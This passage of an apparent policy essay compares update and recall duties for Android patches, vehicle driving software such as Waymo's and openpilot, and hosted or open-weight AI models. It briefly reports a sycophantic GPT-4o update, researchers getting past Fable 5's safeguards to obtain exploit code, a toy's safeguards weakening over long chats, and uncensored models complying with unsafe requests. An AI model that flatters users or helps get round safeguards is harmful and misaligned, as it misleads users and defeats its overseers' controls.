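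That release protects the people who install it, but it also gives attackers another source of information, because they can compare it with the ordinary release and work out what changed. If one company can ship these patches half a year early, the long wait mainly serves makers that need more time. Whether users gain overall depends on whether those makers update more phones. Deng and colleagues' records don't cover this, because they end in 2024, before the change.

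Google's bulletins have not always followed the new pattern. *Android Security Patch Levels* lists 119 flaws for June 2026, 180 for September, 25 for October and 215 for November, but gives no details for July or August. Those two months may have had nothing urgent to fix. November is harder to explain, since it isn't a quarterly month and Google reported no attacks using any of the 215 flaws. December is a quarterly month, but its update fixed only 85 flaws (CyberSec24's *Android December Update Fixes 85 Security Flaws* (2026)).

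Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026) reports that Google has also cut its source code releases for new Android versions from four a year to two, in the second and fourth quarters. Google says this simplifies development and makes the code more stable. Developers who build their own versions of Android without access to Google's private code must therefore wait longer for new features and improvements.

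Google's policy on security patches is less clear. Android Authority reported in September 2025 that Google had stopped releasing source code for the monthly security updates, which would prevent most independent versions of Android from offering them. In January 2026 Google told the publication that it would keep publishing security patches every month, "just as it does today". Google added links to the source patches four days after the November 2026 bulletin. Independent developers can apparently still get the fixes listed in a bulletin, but must wait for those Google holds back.

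### How long the law makes phone makers provide updates

Google first tried to set a minimum update period by contract. In 2018 The Verge obtained a leaked, unverified agreement that required phone makers to provide two years of security updates or risk losing certification for future phones (The Hacker News' *Google Makes 2 Years of Android Security Updates Mandatory for Device Makers* (2018)). Competition has since led to much longer promises for expensive phones. Google offered seven years with the Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung matched it with the Galaxy S24 in 2024.

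The European Union's ecodesign rules for phones and tablets have applied to new models since 20 June 2025. They require a maker to provide free updates for at least five years after it stops placing a model on the EU market. If the maker supplies the last unit of a phone in June 2027, updates must continue until at least June 2032, so someone who bought the phone at its launch in 2025 is covered for seven years. A security update must reach users within four months of the public release of its source code, or of the update itself if the code isn't public.

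The wording has two weaknesses. First, the five-year rule applies to makers "if they provide" updates, so a maker could argue that it doesn't have to write any and only has to keep existing ones free and available. The European Commission presents the rule as a guarantee of five years of updates, which is plainly its purpose. Second, the four-month deadline starts later when Google moves an ordinary fix from a monthly bulletin to a quarterly one, even though phone makers may already have the patch.

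Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act requires makers of phones and other connected consumer products to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. The rules took effect on 29 April 2024, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act sets no minimum length, so a maker can comply by announcing a short period. Publishing the period should help buyers compare phones, and it addresses Acar and colleagues' complaint that few makers gave a guaranteed date. But the Act sets no deadline for delivering a fix within the period, and delivery times varied widely in their records.

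Both laws put the duty on the phone's maker or importer, not on Google as the supplier of Android. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add support duties for connected products from December 2027. A phone maker can hardly support a model for longer than the chip maker supports the chip, so it needs the chip maker to commit to at least as long a period. In February 2025 Qualcomm and Google announced a programme that would allow up to eight years of updates for phones with certain new Qualcomm chips.

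### The costs of central updating

Phones depend more on Google as it updates more of their software directly. In May 2019 the American government restricted trade with the Chinese phone maker Huawei, and Huawei's later phones came without Google's apps. Google could not send those phones fixes through Play services or the Play Store, so Huawei had to build its own replacements, which smaller makers would find much harder.

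A central update can also spread a fault to many makers' phones at once. In March 2021, apps including Gmail began crashing on Android phones around the world. Google traced the crashes to a fault in the system it uses to run experiments and change settings in Chrome and WebView. It released a fix through the Play Store within about a day. A faulty update from one phone maker would have affected only that maker's customers, though a phone maker would have been unlikely to repair so many phones so quickly.

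Repairs aren't always easy. In January 2024, a Google Play system update, the channel that Mainline uses, left some Pixel owners unable to open their files or use the camera. Google's first remedy required them to connect their phones to a computer and type commands.

Google can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a small share of phones first, as phone makers and operators do. But Jones and colleagues estimated that these staged releases took around two weeks. By the time the last phones get the fix, attackers have usually published most of the exploits.

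## Who must update or recall a vehicle built on someone else's driving software

Vehicle law makes one named firm, normally the manufacturer, responsible for the whole vehicle, including the parts and software it bought from others. Its suppliers may have duties too, but the manufacturer can't escape its own by blaming them. This avoids much of the problem with Android, where a fix can stall at any of several companies and the phone's owner may never learn which one caused the delay.

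Regulators apply this rule at different stages. The European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries use United Nations regulations, which require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator acts mainly after the sale, through recalls.

### UN rules on updates and suppliers

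The original version of UN Regulation 156, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires a manufacturer to show an approval authority that it has a sound process for updating its vehicles' software. The authority assesses the process, tests a vehicle of the type, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It can check the manufacturer again at any time.

Suppose a carmaker buys its lane-keeping software from a supplier, and the supplier sends a corrected version. Before releasing the update, the carmaker must identify the cars that need it, check that it is compatible with their last known software and hardware, and identify any other systems that depend on the lane-keeping software. It must also check whether the update changes anything the approval authority approved or adds a function the car didn't have. If so, the old test results may no longer apply to the car,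 and the carmaker may need further approval. The carmaker also keeps a register of the exact software versions in each approved system before and after every update.

If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for and what it will change. If driving during the installation might be dangerous, the manufacturer must prevent it.

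These requirements largely prevent a supplier from updating cars directly, as Google updates Play services on phones, unless the carmaker has first checked and recorded the update. They govern only how a manufacturer updates its vehicles. The original version sets no deadline for fixing a flaw or minimum support period.

Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, partly fills this gap. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires manufacturers to keep monitoring for attacks and vulnerabilities, including in cars already on the road, and to deal with serious ones "within a reasonable timeframe". Their security process must cover a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type goes out of use. It is unclear how an authority would enforce this decades later. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a request to a UN working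 party for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends.

Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to identify and manage security risks from its suppliers. The manufacturer has to collect and verify information along the supply chain, and the authority must refuse approval if it doesn't receive enough information. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to avoid a supplier that won't explain its software, but a manufacturer that downloads Autoware has no supplier to ask for an explanation.

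Both regulations are still changing. Amendments to Regulation 156 became binding on 4 June 2026 in the countries that apply it (United Nations, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN group set up a team in May to work out how authorities could approve components separately under the two regulations. A supplier might then get its driving computer approved once and sell it to several carmakers, much as chip makers do with the "safety element out of context" in ISO 26262. Each carmaker would presumably still have to show that the computer was secure in its own vehicle.

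### Who reports a defective part in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees American vehicle recalls, and its rules on reporting defects are in Part 573 of Title 49 of the federal regulations. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) makes each vehicle manufacturer responsible for safety defects in its vehicles and their original equipment, essentially the parts installed before the first buyer receives the vehicle. The maker of replacement equipment, which includes most things added later, is responsible for defects in that equipment. CustomsMobile's *Defect and noncompliance responsibility* shows the same wording in 2025.

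Once a manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It must describe the defect, estimate how many vehicles have it, list the events that led to the decision and explain how it will provide a free remedy. It can send any missing details later. If another firm made the faulty part, the vehicle manufacturer must name that firm. A part maker that files a report must name every manufacturer that bought the part, so NHTSA can trace the defect to other companies' cars.

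If only one vehicle manufacturer used the part, a report from either that manufacturer or the part maker counts for both. If several used it, the part maker must report on the part, and each vehicle manufacturer must report on its own vehicles. This wording was unchanged as of January 2025, according to FindLaw. The distinction makes sense because a sole customer knows about every affected vehicle, while one of several customers knows only about its own. Whichever firm runs the recall then sends NHTSA quarterly progress reports.

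When a part maker reports a defect, the vehicle manufacturers are still responsible for the repair. In an old letter about a faulty fan, NHTSA explained that the manufacturers of vehicles containing the fan would have to recall and remedy it. Another letter concerned a vehicle manufacturer that approved the wrong flashers for its vehicles. NHTSA considered this "incorrect use of properly functioning equipment" and said the vehicle manufacturer was responsible, not the flasher maker.

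### One driving stack in three makes of car

Suppose a supplier sells the same driving stack, the full set of software that drives a car, to three carmakers. The supplier discovers that the software sometimes misses a stationary motorcycle at night and decides that this is a safety defect. Within five working days, it must report the defect to NHTSA and name the three carmakers. Each carmaker must also report if it finds the defect in its own cars, so NHTSA could receive four reports about one software error.

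The carmakers may reach different conclusions. The third might decide that its 5,000 cars are safe because it added a radar that detects the motorcycles. It would need good evidence, because NHTSA can also determine that a defect exists. The supplier would probably write the correction, but each carmaker would have to test it in its own cars and deliver it. The first carmaker might send it wirelessly within days, while the second might have to ask 25,000 owners to visit a dealer.

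Suppose that only the second carmaker's cars fail to detect motorcycles, because it mounted the camera lower than the supplier's manual allowed. Under the reasoning in the flasher letter, the carmaker alone would be responsible for the recall. The same would apply to the van maker whose vans drove faster than the supplier of their pedestrian detector had assumed.

Part 573 works less well for software that carmakers download for free. Carmakers would still be responsible for the software, because it would be original equipment in their cars. But the Autoware Foundation, for example, has no list of purchasers to give NHTSA, and it is unclear whether the Foundation would count as an equipment manufacturer. If one carmaker found a flaw and recalled its cars, other users of the code might have to learn about the flaw from the published recall report.

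### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, installs its driving system in cars that other firms build, such as the electric Jaguar pictured in an NPR report on one of its recalls. Waymo files these recalls itself, as the maker of the driving system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists Waymo's fifth-generation system as the recalled item and mentions neither a carmaker nor any manufacturer that bought the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists the version of the driving software that preceded the 7 November 2024 release. Filing this way fits Part 573 if Waymo adds the system after the carmaker has delivered the car, because the system would then count as replacement equipment.

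The 2026 report describes how Waymo delivered one fix. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June and began sending out new software on 16 June. By 29 June, all 3,871 affected cars had the new software. Waymo owned all of them, so it had no other owners or dealers to notify. A typical Android update would still be missing from many phones after that long.

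The new software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. The figures don't include the distance driven, so the rate per mile may have fallen. California's regulator still considered the incidents an imminent danger and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

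Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which Rivers says appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no permanent fix yet, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other followed a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing that second recall.

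Waymo had also finished updating its cars by the time it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether that update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had sent it out, according to Claims Journal.

| Recall filed | Problem | State of the fix when Waymo filed |
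|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Risk of hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Newer software available since November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Setting off too soon near stopped school buses | All cars updated |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Temporary limits in place; permanent fix in development |
| July 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | All cars updated |
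| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police directing traffic | All cars updated |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Freeway trips stopped; permanent fix in development |

A temporary restriction doesn't end a recall. Waymo limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps to address the flooding defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but NHTSA still required an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

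Waymo could restrict its cars immediately because it also operates them. A supplier that had sold the same system to three carmakers would need the carmakers to cooperate, and perhaps thousands of owners too. Waymo's recalls show that a software developer can take on the legal duty to recall, but they reveal little about how well a recall would work when other firms control the cars.

### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

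Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a firm other than the carmaker to be responsible for how a car drives itself. Before the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, it must identify an "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the carmaker or the company that developed the driving software. The entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts. It must also have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to meet these obligations.

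If the car drives dangerously, the government can fine the entity, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. For journeys with nobody in that role, the Act requires a separate licensed operator, whose duties might include dealing with breakdowns.

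This gives the duty to the firm that understands the driving software, but that firm may not control updates. If a software developer is the authorised entity, the carmaker may still hold the approval for the car's update process under Regulation 156. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* covers this approval among those the agency handles in Britain. A developer in this position would need a contract that obliges the carmaker to test and release urgent fixes quickly. Without one, the developer could lose its authorisation because the carmaker was slow.

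Much of the system depends on further regulations. The government says it aims to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that companies could apply to run small taxi and bus-like pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the Act.

### China and the UN rules on automated driving

China holds the carmaker responsible, even though many Chinese carmakers buy driver-assistance software from companies such as Huawei and Momenta. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and remote updates. It requires carmakers to file their updates with the authorities before release. If an update changes a car's approved technical characteristics, the carmaker must first get permission. Updates that add automated driving functions need the industry ministry's approval.

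The authorities worried that carmakers might release unfinished features and fix them later, or use a routine update to repair a defect without declaring a recall. In April 2025, after three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 crash, the ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance thoroughly, make fewer updates and stop exaggerating what the systems could do. That September, Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s over a weakness in their motorway assistance and corrected it with a remote update. Xiaomi makes both the car and its driving software, so the recall doesn't show how two firms would divide the work.

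A mandatory Chinese standard for vehicle software updates has applied to new models since 1 January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires carmakers to manage updates through a documented process. The ministry has also drafted a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance, with a planned start in 2027.

The UN regulations on automated driving also put their duties on the manufacturer. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver must keep watching the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to demonstrate their safety management system every three years and report annually on how the assistance performs, until production ends. A carmaker that bought the software would need data from its cars and probably the supplier's help to interpret that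 data.

In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. The draft was due for a final vote in June. It requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, have its safety management audited and report on performance after release. A software supplier may write much of the safety case, but the manufacturer has to defend it to the authority.

### When the owner installs the software

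openpilot doesn't fit this pattern, because the car's owner installs it after the carmaker has finished its work. In 2016 comma.ai planned to sell a $999 device called the comma one, which would have added driver assistance to certain cars. On 27 October NHTSA sent the company a special order, a legally binding demand for information. It asked how the device worked, which cars it suited and how comma.ai had tested it. The company had until 10 November to reply and faced fines of up to $21,000 a day if it didn't. NHTSA also urged it to delay sales until it could be sure the device was safe.

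George Hotz, the company's founder, cancelled the comma one the day after the order, though the order did not ban the device or find a defect in it. He wrote that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, comma.ai published openpilot as free, open-source software, along with a design for the hardware to run it. The company later began selling devices itself.

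If comma.ai's current device had a safety defect, the company would probably have to recall it. In its 2016 guidance on automated vehicle technology, NHTSA treats software, including software added after sale, as equipment it can regulate. A device that an owner adds to a car is replacement equipment under Part 573, so its maker is responsible for defects. comma.ai could send out a fix quickly because its devices receive updates over the air. The carmaker would not be responsible for openpilot but would remain responsible for defects in the car itself. However, if a dealer installed the device before delivery with the carmaker's express authorisation, it would be original equipment and the carmaker would be responsible for it.

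Responsibility for a recall is harder to assign when someone has altered the software. Suppose a volunteer publishes a fork that brakes too late, and 2,000 owners install it on comma.ai's devices. comma.ai could argue that its device worked properly and that someone else changed the software. The volunteer may have sold nothing, may not know who the users are, and might not count as an equipment manufacturer. The owners have no duty to recall their own cars. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but the ban doesn't cover owners.

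A ban from comma.ai's servers wouldn't stop the fork, but the carmaker might be able to by making the car accept commands only from its own equipment. Regulation 155 already gives carmakers a reason to do this in the countries that apply it, because an attacker could send false commands over the same network. The change would also block the official version of openpilot.

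## Changing or withdrawing an AI model that others build on

Waymo needed two weeks to update its own robotaxis, but the provider of a hosted AI model can change it for every integrator at once. This might make hosting safer than publishing the weights, but a product built on a hosted model can also start behaving differently after its maker has tested it. An integrator with a downloaded copy keeps the model it tested, including any flaws.

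### Fixed versions and aliases

Every request to a hosted model contains the model's name. Some names, such as the dated "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four such redirects of the alias "chat-latest" between June and November 2026. OpenAI offers this alias for trying out ChatGPT's latest model and recommends other names for finished products. Google Cloud has aliases that always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model.

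Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, lets them choose whether to switch automatically when a new default version appears, when their current version is retired, or never. If a customer chooses never, its product stops working when the model is retired.

Suppose a provider discovers that a model gives dangerous advice about combining medicines, and trains a corrected version. Products that use an alias get the correction as soon as the provider points the alias to the new version. Products that use a fixed version may keep giving the bad advice for months, until their makers switch. But products on the alias also get every other change before their makers have tested it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's pre-release tests had not prevented this, and it began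 to reverse the update three days after releasing it. A product that always used ChatGPT's newest model would have received both the fault and the repair without its maker doing anything.

An integrator benefits from staying on a fixed version of a model only if it has test results worth preserving. If it has never tested its product with that version, staying on it delays safety fixes for little benefit.

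A provider can change even a named version of a model after releasing it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had impaired both models' image understanding. It advised firms whose products handle images to rerun their tests.

### Testing a replacement

A new version of a model can break a product even if it is better overall. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. Those marks, which a person would have ignored, would have caused a product that ran the answers automatically to fail.

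The first draft of the paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", so the model's usual answer had changed more than its ability. Such a change in behaviour can matter as much to an integrator as a change in ability.

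OpenAI recommends sending typical requests to both the old and new versions of a model and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. Engineers call this a regression test. For example, a firm that sells a homework helper for children might keep a list of 100 risky questions, such as how to light a match or how many painkillers to take. The old version handles 97 of them safely and the new one 94, because it fixes two of the three earlier failures but adds five. If both versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur by chance about 45% of the time. The firm should still read the five new failures, since one may tell a child how to light a match. It could then change its system prompt or add a filter, and test again.

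Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model is safe. A model with a true failure rate of p passes n independent questions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 questions is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. If children asked 10,000 such questions a day, a 3% failure rate would produce 300 dangerous answers a day. To show that the failure rate is much lower, the firm would need thousands of test questions and a reliable way to mark the answers.

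### Retirement notices

Integrators can't keep using the same version of a model indefinitely, because providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. In the 2024 version of that page, the company promised at least six months. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, 60 days later. Integrators that use Anthropic's models through a cloud platform have to check which dates apply, since Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own.

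OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, and at least three for image models and specialised variants. A preview model may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI didn't explain the difference in its notice. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that three months was less than the required notice.

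Firms that fine-tuned one of these models will lose their versions on the same day. OpenAI is also closing self-service fine-tuning, and even existing customers can't start new training after 6 January. A firm with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore have to get the same behaviour from a newer model through prompts, or move to a provider that still offers fine-tuning.

Google sometimes replaces a model instead of letting requests fail. In September 2026 it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but said it was not retiring them and would run them "until further notice". On 1 December it announced retirements and automatic routing that affected Gemini 2.5, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Automatic routing presumably sends requests for an old model to a newer one. That would keep products running, but an integrator that missed the announcement might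 not notice that its product was using a different model.

### Filters around an unchanged model

A provider can also change what users receive without altering the model. Anthropic puts classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, around its models to check requests and answers. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, these classifiers sent some questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be far higher for a specialised product. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a rate of 100% on a programming test called ProgramBench.

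A provider can change a filter to block a newly discovered misuse in every product that uses the model, including those on a fixed version. This avoids much of the delay that fixed versions cause, but it can also make an integrator's test results outdated while the model's name stays the same.

Integrators have to prepare for blocked requests. Anthropic's own apps automatically send a blocked request to the other model, but firms that use its API must set this up themselves.

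One of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible at first. It worsened the model's answers to some questions about developing advanced AI without telling the user. In a notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, and that an invisible one could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The change was right for integrators, because a firm can't design a test or a backup for a filter it doesn't know about.

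### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

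The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the withdrawal removed little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Moonshot has published the weights of models in its K2 series, and an American order could not withdraw them.

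The withdrawal quickly affected firms further down the supply chain. Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a status notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), which had just added Fable 5 to its programming assistant, Copilot, suspended the model throughout the product. Copilot users could switch to one of the other Claude models GitHub offered, but a product that relied on Fable 5 alone would have stopped responding.

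Switching models could create legal problems as well as technical ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their promises to customers, data-handling restrictions and validation procedures before moving work to another model. It also recommends looking for aliases and automatic routing that might still lead to a withdrawn model. Few firms can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but the same order against a year-old model would probably have disrupted many more products.

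The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services regained access soon afterwards. Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after:

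| Task | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from the data that running software produces | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Connecting pieces of software | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional-services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

A product that helped consultants would hardly have been affected, while one that diagnosed software faults could have lost over a quarter of its successes. Neither firm could have learned this from the model's name. On 7 August Anthropic loosened a different filter. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). A firm would have needed to test its product three times in two months to keep up with the changes.

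### FoloToy's suspension

An outside group, PIRG, also found the fault in Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear, and published its findings on 13 November 2025. Its researchers had noticed that the bear's safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, which a list of single questions like the homework firm's would not have revealed. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days.

A suspension has an advantage over an ordinary toy recall because it also works on bears that families have already bought. OpenAI stopped supplying answers without any parent having to read a notice or return a bear, although finding the fault had been slow.

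FoloToy had halted sales but resumed them later that month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. OpenAI had no say in the bear's switch to Coze or how anyone tested the new model.

### Published weights can't be recalled

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and posted copies on Hugging Face. Microsoft had no technical means of getting the copies back, and it had no obvious legal right to do so because the model's Apache licence allowed people to share them.

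Altered versions of a model can multiply as well. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees linking fine-tuned models to the ones they came from. Licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the original terms. Model cards became shorter and contained more automatically generated text. A developer's warnings and conditions can therefore disappear after a few generations, even though the model may still have the flaws that the warnings described. The trees depend on people declaring which model they started from, so they probably miss many descendants.

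Some people alter models to remove their safeguards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2025) identified 8,608 collections of files for these altered models on Hugging Face and tested 20 of the models. Those 20 complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. More than half of the collections used a file format designed for home computers.

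A corrected release reaches only the people who choose to install it. An integrator that has fine-tuned the old model must repeat its fine-tuning on the new one, test the result and update its product. The integrator can't safely copy the correction into its own version, because the correction and the fine-tuning alter the same model weights.

Many integrators also depend on an intermediary between them and the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress or adapt other developers' models. When the original developer corrects a model, an integrator that uses a compressed version has to wait for the intermediary to compress the corrected one, or compress it itself. Android updates pass through a similar chain, except that Google can update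 some parts of a licensed phone directly.

### What a hosting site can remove or label

Hugging Face can delete a model, disable its downloads or label it as not suitable for all audiences. A developer can require people to request access before downloading. It can also add a notice to an old model's page that directs visitors to a newer version, but only people who return to the page will see it.

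The site also works with a security company, Protect AI, to scan models. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These scans look for dangerous code hidden in the files, so a model that passes them can still produce harmful answers, such as instructions for a child on how to light matches.

A model removed from one site often reappears on another. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on the site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In July, 404 Media reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of these models and posted them on Hugging Face.

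Removal can still reduce casual use. In Sokhansanj's study, the top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads of models with weakened safeguards, so a hosting site could make most of the popular ones harder to find by acting against fairly few accounts. This would not affect copies people already had, and someone determined to find another copy probably could.

### What providers learn about misuse and failures

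The provider of a hosted model can examine requests and answers, but how far back it can look depends on its contracts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that it can detect misuse and study how people bypass its safeguards. GitHub told Copilot customers that Anthropic kept no such data from the other Claude models in Copilot. Anthropic acknowledged that the 30-day rule had real downsides with customers, many of whom presumably don't want another company to store their code. A provider that keeps nothing can still block a request as it arrives, but after an accident it can't search old conversations for similar cases.

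OpenAI monitors some of GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent, when it carries out long tasks with software tools. Its checks can raise a safety alert or stop a conversation for review. But a provider sees only what passes through its computers. It could see that a model explained how to light a match, but it would learn that a child then burned a hand only if the integrator or the family reported it.

The developer of an open-weight model sees much less. It can count downloads from its own page and may know who requested access, but otherwise it relies mainly on public comments, news reports and research papers.

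Outside researchers can often learn more about a model they have downloaded than about one its provider hosts. Cao and colleagues could examine their models' internal activity, and another team can repeat their tests on the same weights years later. Independent testers of Fable 5 couldn't always tell whether it or Opus 4.8 was answering, and any change to the filters could make their results out of date. But if a researcher finds a serious flaw in a downloaded model, nobody has a complete list of the firms that need to know.

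## Legal duties along the supply chain

A company that finds a flaw in its AI model has to warn the firms that build on it only if a law or contract requires it. Public law can make firms test and document their products, and report and repair flaws, before anyone is hurt, and regulators can fine firms that don't. In the European Union, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act put such duties on both suppliers and integrators. The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states have passed their own.

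### What model providers must do in Europe

The AI Act of 2024 treats a foundation model separately from the products built on it. The company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is the model's provider. An integrator is usually the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished application. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. If a software firm uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, OpenAI is the model provider, the software firm is the system provider and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

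Article 53 requires model providers to write documentation for integrators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must supply it without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers must also keep a more detailed file for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and publish a summary of the training data.

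The file for the AI Office includes the results of the provider's own tests. The Commission's list for integrators doesn't include them, although the documentation is supposed to help integrators understand what the model can and can't do. A toymaker could therefore receive everything on the list without learning whether anyone had tested the model on questions from small children.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The provider must test the model, including with hostile inputs; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within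 two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because it holds that the risk still exists and that the safeguards are part of what the provider must do to address it.

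### Relief for open-source models

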